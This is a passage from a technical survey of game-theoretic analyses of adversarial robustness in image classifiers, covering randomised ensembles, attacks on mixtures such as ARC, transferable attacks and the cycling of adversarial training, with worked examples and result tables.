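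An exact equilibrium exists whenever the designer has finitely many classifiers. For infinite sets, Meunier and colleagues prove that one exists if the parameters form a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them, meaning it can jump down but not up. Error counts usually violate the second condition. If the boundary moves continuously with the parameters, an input becomes an error as soon as the boundary reaches it, so the count jumps up. For neural networks, the theorem therefore generally guarantees only an approximate equilibrium.

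Meunier and colleagues take the result as a sign that randomised classifiers could be substantially more robust. That would require V_rand to be well below V_det, and the theorem gives no information about V_det.

### When a single classifier is enough

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier predicts +1 at x. Each threshold α between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that predicts +1 wherever h(x) is above α.

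Consider an input of class −1, and let H be the highest value that h reaches within ε of it. Under attack, the randomised classifier errs on this input with probability H. The single classifier errs if α is below H. So if we drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, the single classifier would also err with probability H. The same argument works for class +1. The adversarial risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average risk over all thresholds, and at least one threshold must do as well as the average. (For some irregular functions h the average is lower than the randomised risk, which only helps the single classifier.)

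With the left and right rules, h is 1/2 outside the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0 inside it. A threshold below 1/2 gives a rule that outputs +1 on both sides of the interval, with an adversarial risk of 1. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives the constant rule, with a risk of 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the coin toss.

If the designer mixes M classifiers, the deterministic replacement is a weighted vote among them. If the designer adds random noise to the input, the replacement is a version of randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by how often its noisy copies fall in each class. Randomness may still save computation, because a vote runs all M classifiers on every input, while the mixture runs only one.

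Finite mixtures therefore bring no gain if, for any two classifiers in the set, the set also contains the classifiers whose +1 regions are the union and the intersection of theirs. The set of all binary classifiers has this property, but the set of linear classifiers does not, since two half-planes usually overlap in a wedge.

This fits with *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022), which allows every binary classifier and proves that a pure equilibrium exists in ordinary d-dimensional space. The attacker picks an altered distribution for each class, and the value of the game is the Bayes error for that pair. The attacker may split the inputs at a single point between several destinations, which Meunier and colleagues would call randomising, so "pure" mainly restricts the designer.

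They also cover other spaces in which midpoints exist. If inputs can take only finitely many values, as with images whose pixels are whole numbers, the two previous theorems together give a pure equilibrium without requiring midpoints, because mixing closes the duality gap and choosing a threshold then removes the need for mixing.

For a limited set of classifiers, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues calculate exactly how much a mixture gains. At each input, they take the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool if it knew the draw. From this they subtract the highest probability of an error that a single change can cause. They call the difference π the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. Then

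$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

In the three-point example, π is 1/2 for the inputs at 0 and zero elsewhere, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. A mixture beats the best classifier in the set exactly when the average gap exceeds how much worse the mixture's members are, on average, than that classifier.

Choosing a classifier at random doesn't help if the classifiers have parallel boundaries, such as linear classifiers with the same weights and different thresholds. If the attacker can fool two of them separately, one change fools both. Randomizing helps most when a single input is surrounded by linear boundaries in every direction, each just within the attacker's reach. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers, but no change fools two of them, so drawing the direction at random reduces the adversarial risk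 from 1 to 0.

A less extreme example in the paper has half of the data at one point in a plane and a sixth at each of three points of the other class. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. By the threshold theorem, either the union or the intersection of their two half-planes gives a single classifier with a risk of at most 1/4. Any single classifier's risk in this example is a multiple of 1/6, so this classifier's risk is at most 1/6, and replacing a straight boundary with a bent one helps more here than randomising.

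With more than two classes, randomisation can help even when the designer can choose any classifier. In the earlier example of three classes at the corners of a triangle, the optimal randomised classifier had a risk of 1/2, while every deterministic classifier had a risk of at least 2/3. At equilibrium the attacker also randomises, moving each input to one of the two nearest midpoints with equal probability. Less is known about when randomisation helps in general. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study this question for discrete data.

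### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, seem to contradict all this. They prove that with two classes there is no pure equilibrium, and that for any single classifier, some mixture does better. Their result differs because they penalize the attacker for changing inputs. They subtract from the error probability either λ times the share of inputs that the attacker moves, or λ times the average distance it moves them, where λ is between 0 and 1. They consider an attack without a penalty unrealistic, since against a self-driving car it would mean altering every image the camera might receive.

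Penalizing the attacker for changing inputs affects which inputs it moves. For example, two Gaussian classes might have means −1 and 1, with a decision boundary at 0 and an attacker that can move each input by up to 0.5. Without a penalty, the attacker can shift each class towards the other by 0.5. The boundary at 0 is still the classifier's best response, so the two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

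If the attacker is penalized for each input it moves, it moves only those that the classifier gets right and that lie within 0.5 of the boundary. All class +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 then cross to the left, and only class −1 inputs remain in that interval. The designer should now label inputs in that interval −1 and, by symmetry, those between −0.5 and 0 as +1. The old attack then no longer makes sense, so the attacker changes it. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of pure strategies is stable under either kind of penalty.

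The mixture's advantage comes partly from the penalty λ that the attacker incurs for each input it moves. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the designer uses the original classifier 95% of the time and the best reply to its attack the other 5%. The second classifier makes some previously safe inputs vulnerable, but attacking them would succeed only 5% of the time, too rarely to justify a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker leaves them alone. Attacks that always succeeded against the original classifier now succeed 95% of the time.

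A penalty of λ per moved input changes the payoff by at most λ, even if the attacker moves every input. So if the game without the penalty has no duality gap between single classifiers and attacks, the gap in the game with the penalty is at most λ. With λ = 0.01, the designer could then gain at most one percentage point by randomising. The two theorems are consistent because an arbitrarily small penalty destroys the pure equilibrium but hardly changes what either side can achieve.

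Pinot and colleagues also conclude that no deterministic classifier ensures optimal robustness against every attack. This is true in the sense that the designer would always want to switch after seeing the attack, but there may still be a best classifier to commit to. In the spam example at the start, no pure equilibrium existed, but a provider that had to announce one filter in advance did best with the link filter, at 40%.

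### Flat decision boundaries

These theorems establish that equilibria exist but don't describe the attacks in them. Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, identify both players' equilibrium strategies in a more restricted game. The game has two classes and a fixed classifier that is correct on all unaltered inputs. The attacker and the defender each add a vector of ℓ2 length at most ε to the input, simultaneously. The attacker's vector may depend on the input, but the defender must use the same vector, or the same distribution over vectors, for every input.

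If the decision boundary is flat near every input, the attacker's best strategy is the Fast Gradient Method, which moves the input a distance ε along the gradient, straight towards the boundary. This is the best reply to every defence, because the defender's vector changes the input's distance to the boundary but not the direction towards it. The defender's best reply is a vector v that maximises φ(v), the share of inputs that stay on the correct side of the boundary after both the attacker's and the defender's changes.

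For example, suppose the boundary is at 0, ε is 1, 70% of the inputs are at 0.5 and the rest are at −3. Without a defence, the attacker flips all the inputs at 0.5. If the defender adds 0.6 to everything, the inputs end up at 0.1 and −1.4 after the attack, and the classifier labels them all correctly. If the two classes were at 0.5 and −0.5 instead, any shift that protected one class would leave the other exposed, so the defender would do best to protect the larger one.

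Pal and Vidal describe their defence as a form of randomised smoothing, since it draws v at random from all the vectors that maximise φ. But they note that always using one of these vectors is just as good. For a linear classifier, adding a constant vector has the same effect as moving the decision boundary.

The flatness assumption is stronger than they suggest, because it requires that no input lies within 2ε of a bend in the boundary. They argue that this is reasonable for networks built from flat pieces because the bends have zero volume. But the region within 2ε of the bends has positive volume, and in high dimensions it could contain much of the data.

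They tested the strategies on all 45 pairs of digits from MNIST and all 45 pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST. These are the average accuracies:

| Attack | Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast Gradient Method | None | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| Fast Gradient Method | Equilibrium defence | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | None | 71.9% | 74.7% |
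| Projected gradient descent | Equilibrium defence | 94.0% | 90.3% |

Surprisingly, the many small steps of projected gradient descent reduce accuracy less than a single step does. This is probably because the accuracies are for a version of each network with a flattened boundary, for which the single step is optimal. The table therefore confirms the calculation but gives little evidence about how well the defence would protect the actual networks.

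### What an equilibrium guarantees

The equilibrium value is the lowest rate of successful attacks that the designer can guarantee, but that rate can be too high for the classifier to be safe. In the three-point example, the equilibrium risk is 50%, no better than ignoring the input. In Pal and Vidal's game, if no shift protects any input, the attacker wins on all of them. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on the data and the budget.

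For a randomised classifier, adversarial risk is also the error rate for a single attempt at each input. A randomised classifier that errs half the time on every attacked input has an adversarial risk of 50%, as does a deterministic classifier that always errs on half of the attacked inputs and never on the rest. If an attacker can submit each input five times and needs only one error, it succeeds on 97% of inputs against the randomised classifier but still only 50% against the deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention research on such repeated attempts, but their theorems concern the average error rate.

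### Attackers with other aims

The zero-sum game assumes that the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible and attacks every input where doing so helps. Few real attackers behave this way. A designer who prepares for such an attacker is still protected against others, because no attacker with the same budget can cause a higher error rate, whatever its aims. But the designer may make sacrifices for protection that isn't needed.

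Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, estimate when a defence is worth its cost in accuracy. They use published results for CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced a network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If a share ρ of the inputs come from an attacker, the overall accuracy is

$$(1-\rho)\times\text{accuracy on unaltered inputs}+\rho\times\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

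By this measure, the undefended network is better when less than about 17% of images are attacked. Most systems probably face far fewer attacks than that. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and an error that an attacker wants may do much more harm than an ordinary one. If it did ten times as much harm, the break-even share would fall to about 2%.

Their game also gives the attacker a reason to stay away. Suppose each attack costs c, a success earns g and a failure costs a further p. An attack with success probability s is then profitable only if

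$$s>\frac{c+p}{g+p}.$$

With c = 1, g = 20 and p = 5, the threshold is 24%. A defence that lowers the success rate to 20% would stop a rational attacker, and making the classifier more robust would bring no further benefit.

Committing first never helps in a zero-sum game, but it can help in this one. Suppose the designer can choose between an accurate but vulnerable network and a defended one with an attack success rate of 20%. If both sides choose at the same time, they can end up in a cycle in which the attacker avoids the defended network, the designer then prefers the more accurate one, and the attacker returns. A designer who visibly commits to the defended network breaks the cycle and gives up only some accuracy.

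The classifier's designer also has to assume a budget for the attacker. In the earlier example with 401 coordinates, the best linear classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 has an adversarial risk of 1.4% at that budget. If the attacker's real budget is 0.2, this classifier's risk is about 25%, compared with 3.6% for the classifier designed for 0.2. Overestimating the budget adds much less risk, since the classifier designed for 0.2 has a risk of 2.6% at 0.05.

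A designer who is unsure of the budget can assign probabilities to the possible values and minimise the average risk. If the budget has a 90% chance of being 0.05 and a 10% chance of being 0.2, the average risk is 3.7% for the first classifier and 2.7% for the second. A compromise that gives each weak coordinate a hundredth of the strong one's weight lowers this to 2.4%. The best classifier for an uncertain budget therefore need not be the best for any of the possible budgets.

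The game also assumes that the designer knows the data distribution, which matters for the argument that two-class problems never need randomisation. In the three-point example, always answering −1 is optimal because half of the data belong to class −1. If the designer doesn't know how common each class is, that rule could be wrong almost every time. Tossing a coin for each input gives an error of 50% whatever the proportions. No single classifier can guarantee this, because the attacker can still move every input to 0. The designer of a spam filter faces this uncertainty, since the spammer also decides how much spam to send.

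## Tests of randomised classifiers and of attacks made without seeing the target

Researchers have tested two predictions of the game-theoretic account on images. The first is that a mixture of classifiers can be more robust than any of its members if the designer has only a limited set to choose from. The second is that an attacker can commit to an attack first and still harm classifiers it has never seen, because the order of play does not matter when both sides randomise.

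### Mixtures of networks on CIFAR-10

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks, based on their theorem that a classifier becomes more robust when mixed with the best response to its attacker. They trained the first network adversarially, then trained the second normally on images produced by attacking the first. For each input, the mixture uses the first network with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%. A change that fools the first network should fail against the second, which was trained on such changes.

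The attack on the mixture was projected gradient descent, adapted to account for both networks and their probabilities, and run for 100 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under this attack, the mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy under attack was 40% for the mixture and 26% for the single network.

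Meunier and colleagues started from a method that repeatedly attacks the current mixture of L fixed networks and shifts probability towards the networks that make fewer errors. If every attack is optimal, the best mixture found in T rounds has a risk within 2√L/√T of the lowest possible. For four networks, this bound falls to one percentage point only after 160,000 rounds, and finding an optimal attack is usually computationally intractable.

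For CIFAR-10 they therefore used a heuristic that also trains the networks. At most steps it picks one network at random and trains it on images attacked to fool the whole mixture, and occasionally it updates the mixture's probabilities. They trained mixtures of up to four networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point, but a mixture of four took about twelve times as long to train. They trained each mixture only twice and used the test images to decide when to stop, so a difference this small could be partly chance.

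In both of these methods, the attacker looks for a single best change to each image. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker randomise too, by adding noise to each step of projected gradient descent. All the networks in the mixture learn from the same attacked images, and the method gives more probability to those with a lower loss.

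They prove that an idealised version of this method approaches a mixed equilibrium. The proof assumes that the initial mixture covers every possible setting of the network's weights, and that the individual networks learn so slowly that they hardly change. The idealised mixture therefore improves by giving more probability to networks that were good from the start. A mixture of four networks can't improve this way, so the proof is little evidence about the version they tested.

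Xie and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, using one attack that raises the cross-entropy loss and another that works on the gaps between class scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Classifier | Unaltered | Cross-entropy attack | Score-gap attack | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, adversarial training | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Pinot and colleagues, 2 networks | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
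| Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2 networks | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 4 networks | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

Pinot's mixture does best under the cross-entropy attack and worst under the other attack. Meunier's small advantage over the single network disappears when the attacks are combined. Xie's mixture of four stays 1.8 points ahead, but even this lead could be overstated, because attacks of this type can miss changes that fool a mixture.

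### Why the first measurements were too high

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the usual attack on a mixture of networks is flawed. The attack follows the gradient of the networks' average loss because the attacker doesn't know which network will handle the image, but a direction that raises the average loss need not fool any of them.

Suppose an input lies at the origin of a plane and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. One linear classifier errs when x₁ is above 0.9, the other errs when x₂ is above 0.9, and the designer chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Moving the input 1 to the right fools the first classifier, and moving it 1 upwards fools the second, so the attacker can cause an error half the time. But an attack that follows the averaged gradient moves the input diagonally. A diagonal step of length 1 raises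 each coordinate by only 0.71 and fools neither classifier, so the mixture appears perfectly robust.

More computation doesn't necessarily help the attacker. If each classifier's score changes by one unit per unit of distance, the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.60 at the end of the diagonal step and 0.54 at the points where one classifier errs. An attacker that maximises the average loss will therefore choose the diagonal step, which fools neither classifier. If the two boundaries lie on opposite sides of the input instead, the gradients cancel and the attack leaves the input unchanged.

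Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each network, it estimates the shortest way across the decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the change found so far. It keeps the new change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers with two classes, if every classifier in the mixture labels the original input correctly and some change within the allowed size makes at least one of them wrong, ARC finds such a change, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

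They trained mixtures by Pinot's method and chose the probabilities that looked best under the averaged attack, which gave the first network about 90%. These are some of the accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks, in per cent, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others:

| Data and network | First network alone | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
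| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

ARC thus turned a gain of about 15 points into a loss of 5 on the first line. The mixture did worse than its first network on every dataset and network tested, including with ℓ2 budgets. Random starting points and ten restarts slightly weakened the averaged attack, raising measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. This fits the explanation above, since restarts help to find a higher average loss, which can mean fewer errors.

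One can see the problem even without ARC. In the ResNet-20 mixture, attacking only the first network would succeed on 54.3% of the images. The mixture uses that network about 90% of the time, so its error would be at least 49% and its accuracy at most 51%. The 61.1% measured with the averaged attack therefore can't be the mixture's true accuracy under attack. The same reasoning applies to Pinot's original result. If the first network in that mixture was as robust as the single network used for comparison, attacking it alone would have reduced the mixture's accuracy to at most 53.6%, below the reported 55%.

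If the second network were always wrong under attack, the ResNet-20 mixture would score about 0.9 × 45.7% = 41.1%. ARC's result of 40.7% is close to that, so the second network added practically nothing to the mixture's accuracy under attack.

Mixtures whose members were trained to fail in different ways did even worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag combined three existing networks that had been trained with another method to resist attacks on each other. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but was defenceless against attacks on itself. When each network was chosen with equal probability, the mixture's accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC.

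### How much a mixture can gain

For two classifiers, the possible gain depends on a single property of the data. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, sort the inputs by what the attacker can do to them. Let q be the probability of using the first classifier. Then the mixture's adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(q)=p_{\text{both}}+q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_2+\max(q,1-q)\,p_{\text{sep}}.$$

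Here p_both is the share of inputs on which one change fools both classifiers, p₁ and p₂ are the shares on which the attacker can fool only the first or only the second, and p_sep is the share on which it can fool either one but not both with the same change. The risk is linear in q on each side of q = 1/2, so its lowest value is always reached at q = 0, 1/2 or 1. The designer can therefore do no better than to toss a fair coin or use one classifier all the time. Probabilities such as 80% or 90% are never the only optimum, so a search that settled on them should have looked suspicious.

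The fair coin beats both classifiers exactly when p_sep exceeds the difference between their adversarial risks. Pinot's mixture is unlikely to meet this condition, because the second network is undefended and its risk is close to 100%. The first network's risk is 58%, so p_sep would have to exceed 42%. Even if no change fooled both networks, the mixture's accuracy under attack could not exceed 50%.

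For M classifiers with adversarial risks R₁ ≤ … ≤ R_M, the bounds are

$$\min_k \frac{R_k}{k}\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\text{mixture})\ \le\ R_M.$$

The upper bound means that a mixture is never less robust than its worst member, which is not true of deterministic ensembles that average the networks' outputs. The lower bound leaves a lot of room for improvement, since it allows a mixture of four networks that each have a risk of 51% to reach an accuracy of up to 87%.

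In practice, mixtures get nowhere near that. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared several ways of combining networks on CIFAR-10, using ARC with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The simplest was to train four networks adversarially from different random weights and draw one for each image. They also proposed a new method, BARRE, in which each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. MRBoost, an earlier method, runs all the networks and combines their outputs. These are the results for ResNet-18:

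| Classifier | Networks run per image | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| Four trained separately, one drawn at random | 1 | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| BARRE, one of four drawn at random | 1 | 83.5% | 52.1% |
| MRBoost, four combined | 4 | 85.1% | 52.2% |

The four separately trained networks should each be about as robust as the single network, and their mixture scores 2.7 points higher. By Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' formula from the previous section, the average matching penny gap is therefore only about 2.7%. Changes that fool one network usually fool the others too.

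BARRE's advantage is therefore mostly speed. It matches the robustness of four combined networks while running only one of them per image, though it must still store all four. Its gain over a single network was measured with ARC, an attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed themselves and that has no guarantee for deep networks, so a stronger attack could reduce the gain.

### What the failed defence says about the theory

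None of this contradicts Pinot's theorem, which assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for each change. The experiments let the attacker change every image without penalty, so they did not test the theorem's prediction. The second network also only approximated the best response that the theorem requires.

The results also don't count against the duality theorem of Meunier and colleagues, which concerns the best mixture of all the classifiers in a set. Training might produce a mixture far from the best one. Checking this would require the trained mixture's error under the strongest attack and the lowest error that any classifier in the set can achieve against some fixed randomised attack. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so if they are close, the trained mixture is nearly optimal. The CIFAR-10 results above only estimate the first number, and the estimates are too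 low whenever the attack misses a change that would cause more errors. They don't show whether the mixtures are poor approximations to an equilibrium or whether the equilibrium itself is hardly better than one network.

### Attacks on classifiers the attacker has not seen

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider an attacker who can neither inspect the target nor send it test inputs. The attacker knows only that the target belongs to a set of classifiers 𝓕, for example those with a particular architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data.

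The attacker trains a generator g, a network that takes an image x, its label y and some random noise z and outputs an altered image within the budget. At the same time, it trains a stand-in classifier f from 𝓕 to label the altered images correctly. The two networks play the game

$$\max_g\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where ℓ is the training loss. Whenever the generator finds a weakness, the stand-in learns to correct it, so the generator has to look for changes that are hard for every classifier in 𝓕 to handle. After training, it can attack any number of images without further optimisation.

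Bose and colleagues prove that the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, so an equilibrium exists. They assume a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a convex distance and a generator that can produce any allowed change. They also assume that 𝓕 is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two classifiers in 𝓕 is also in 𝓕. The set of all classifiers is convex, as is the set of linear classifiers on fixed features, but the set of networks with a fixed architecture generally isn't.

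Under the equilibrium attack, every classifier in 𝓕 has a loss at least as high as the value of the game, but this guarantee can be weak if 𝓕 contains a robust classifier. In the earlier example with one strong and 400 weak coordinates, the equilibrium attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 moves the strong coordinate by 0.2 and each weak one by 0.1, which makes the weak ones useless. The Bayes classifier then errs on about 10% of the inputs, compared with 56% under the attack designed for it. The equilibrium attack is much milder because it is chosen to maximise the lowest loss that any classifier in 𝓕 can achieve. At a budget of 0.05, however, the equilibrium attack moves every coordinate by 0.05, which is also the best attack on the Bayes classifier.

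Most real targets are ordinary networks trained for accuracy, so Bose and colleagues add a term that rewards the stand-in for classifying unaltered images correctly. In the example, a large enough weight on this term would turn the stand-in into the Bayes classifier and the attack into the one that causes a 56% error rate. They report that the term is essential for the most effective attacks.

*Adversarial Example Games* tests its method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The abstract on Meta's research site gives average relative improvements over earlier attacks of 27.5% against undefended models and 47.2% against robust ones. Another version gives 29.9% for undefended models. Because these improvements are relative, an increase of 47.2% over an attack that fooled 20% of the images would bring the rate to about 29%.

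The improvements are good evidence that training against an opponent that adapts makes attacks transfer better. They are weaker evidence for the equilibrium theory, because the networks don't satisfy its assumptions and the best attacks need the extra term. Some targets also had architectures the attacker had not trained against, and the theory's guarantee doesn't cover targets outside 𝓕.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) uses a zero-sum game to show that classification tasks have either a transferable attack or a defence. It also uses public-key encryption to construct a task that has a transferable attack, but, as with the cryptographic tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, little can be inferred from this example about photographs.

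### Games over sets of possible answers

Recent work has applied the game to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes instead of a single one. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the true class, say 90% of the time, and uses separate labelled images, called calibration images, to set a probability threshold. If the network gives the true class a probability of at least 0.2 on 90% of the calibration images, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The 90% guarantee holds only if new images resemble the calibration images, so an attacker can break it by altering the new images.

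In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) restore the guarantee for a known list of attacks. They calibrate on images altered by each attack and keep the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. If one attack lowers the probability in the example from 0.2 to 0.05, the set must contain every class with a probability of at least 0.05. The set then often contains more classes, which makes it less useful.

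The size of the set is the payoff of a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an attack from the list to make the sets large, and the defender picks a network, or a mixture of networks, to keep them small. Each defended network was trained against one of the attacks. Both lists are finite, so the players can calculate a mixed equilibrium. On three collections of medical images, the best defence was often a single robust network. We would expect this if one network is much more robust than the rest, as with the two-classifier formula above.

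The attacker in this game is fairly weak. Its gradient attacks use the gradients of the undefended network, so it can choose among ready-made attacks but can't design one for the defence it faces. A later paper, *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2026), extends the experiments to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reports that the equilibrium defence keeps the promised coverage with minimal set sizes. The proof again covers only attacks within the defined list. Pinot's mixture gives reason for caution here, since it also held up until someone designed an attack for it.

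For ordinary classification, randomised defences tested against attacks designed for mixtures are a few percentage points more robust than a single network of the same size. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a larger adversarially trained network can match the robustness of four combined networks with the same amount of computation, so a system that can run all four may not need an ensemble. Drawing one of the four at random is more useful when the system has enough memory for several networks but can only run a small one on each image.

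## Adversarial training as play in the game

Adversarial training produced the first network in Pinot's mixture and every network in Dbouk and Shanbhag's best mixtures. In this method, the attacker and the classifier play the game by taking turns, and they might not settle at an equilibrium. Because training uses a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, it could also settle at a point with high adversarial risk.

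### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form. With θ for the network's weights and L for the training loss, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

This is adversarial risk with a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, in place of the error count. Almost every small change to the weights leaves the error count unchanged, so its gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent cannot minimize it.

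In each round of adversarial training, the attacker alters the input and the learner then updates the weights. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 2), the input is (1, 0.2) with class +1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The score is 1.4 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.22. The attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.3, which gives (0.7, −0.1), a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The learner then takes a gradient step to reduce the loss on the attacked input. With a step size of 1, the weights become (1.26, 1.96). A step on the unaltered input would have given (1.20, 2.04). The adversarial step therefore makes the classifier rely less on the second coordinate, whose sign the attacker can reverse, whereas the ordinary step would have made it rely on that coordinate more.

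For a linear classifier, the attacker can calculate the worst change in one go. For a network, the gradient varies from point to point, so projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size α:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Here Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed input. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 are a common choice.

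The classical minimax theorem assumes a payoff that is convex in the designer's choice and concave in the attacker's, but a neural network's loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation. Randomising restores convexity and concavity, as in Meunier and colleagues' theorem, but ordinary training produces a single network. The objective still makes sense without the theorem because it describes a designer who commits first. But nothing guarantees that gradient steps find the worst perturbation or the best weights, or that the network and the attack on it form an equilibrium.

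Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that the attacker's half of the problem is manageable. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final perturbations were far apart, often at nearly right angles, but had very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find much higher losses. Their best networks classified 89% of MNIST images and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

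Restarts can only show that the search reliably finds high losses. The averaged attack on mixtures also found them reliably but still missed many errors.

### Best responses that cycle

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies adversarial training in which each player makes a full best response in every round. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, and the learner then trains a new classifier on the perturbed data until it can't improve further.

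The learner trains a linear classifier by minimising the loss of a support vector machine with a penalty on large weights. Feature i has a mean of μᵢ for class +1 and −μᵢ for class −1, and the features are independent given the class. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| is greater than the ℓ∞ budget ε, and non-robust otherwise.

The weight on a non-robust feature provably never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If the weight is positive, the attacker shifts the feature by ε against the class. The feature's mean for class +1 becomes μᵢ − ε, which is zero or negative, so the new classifier gives it a negative or zero weight. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, and the weight can become positive again.

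The earlier example with 401 coordinates (one mean of 2, 400 means of 0.1 and a budget of 0.2) shows the cycle. Suppose the learner always picks the most accurate classifier for the perturbed data it receives. The weights of this classifier are the means of the coordinates in that data.

In round 1, the attacker lowers every class +1 mean by 0.2. The strong mean is now 1.8 and the weak means are −0.1, so the learner gives each weak coordinate a weight of −0.1. In round 2, the attacker again lowers the strong coordinate but raises the weak ones, since their weights are now negative. The weak means become 0.3, and the learner gives each weak coordinate a weight of 0.3. Round 3 starts from positive weights, as round 1 did, so it produces the same classifier.

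| Classifier | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Bayes classifier) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.23% | 56% |
| After round 1 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 56% | 99.9% |
| After round 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.64% | 92% |
| After round 3 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 56% | 99.9% |
| Equilibrium | 1.8 | 0 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Each new classifier has very low error on its training data. The round 1 classifier misclassifies only 0.36% of that data, but it has learned the attacker's last move as if it were a property of the classes.

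The last row is the equilibrium, in which the attacker lowers the weak means only to zero, as in the discussion of unseen targets. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has a pure equilibrium of this kind and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. If a zero-sum game has two equilibria, the learner's strategy in each is a best response to the attacker's strategy in either. The penalty on the weights makes the learner's best response to any attack unique, so the two equilibria must have the same classifier.

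"Robust" has a narrow meaning in this result. If every feature has a mean below ε, the equilibrium classifier's weights are all zero, so it ignores its input. A nonlinear classifier might still do better, for example by using a feature that is usually zero but occasionally too large for the attacker to hide.

### Does real training cycle?

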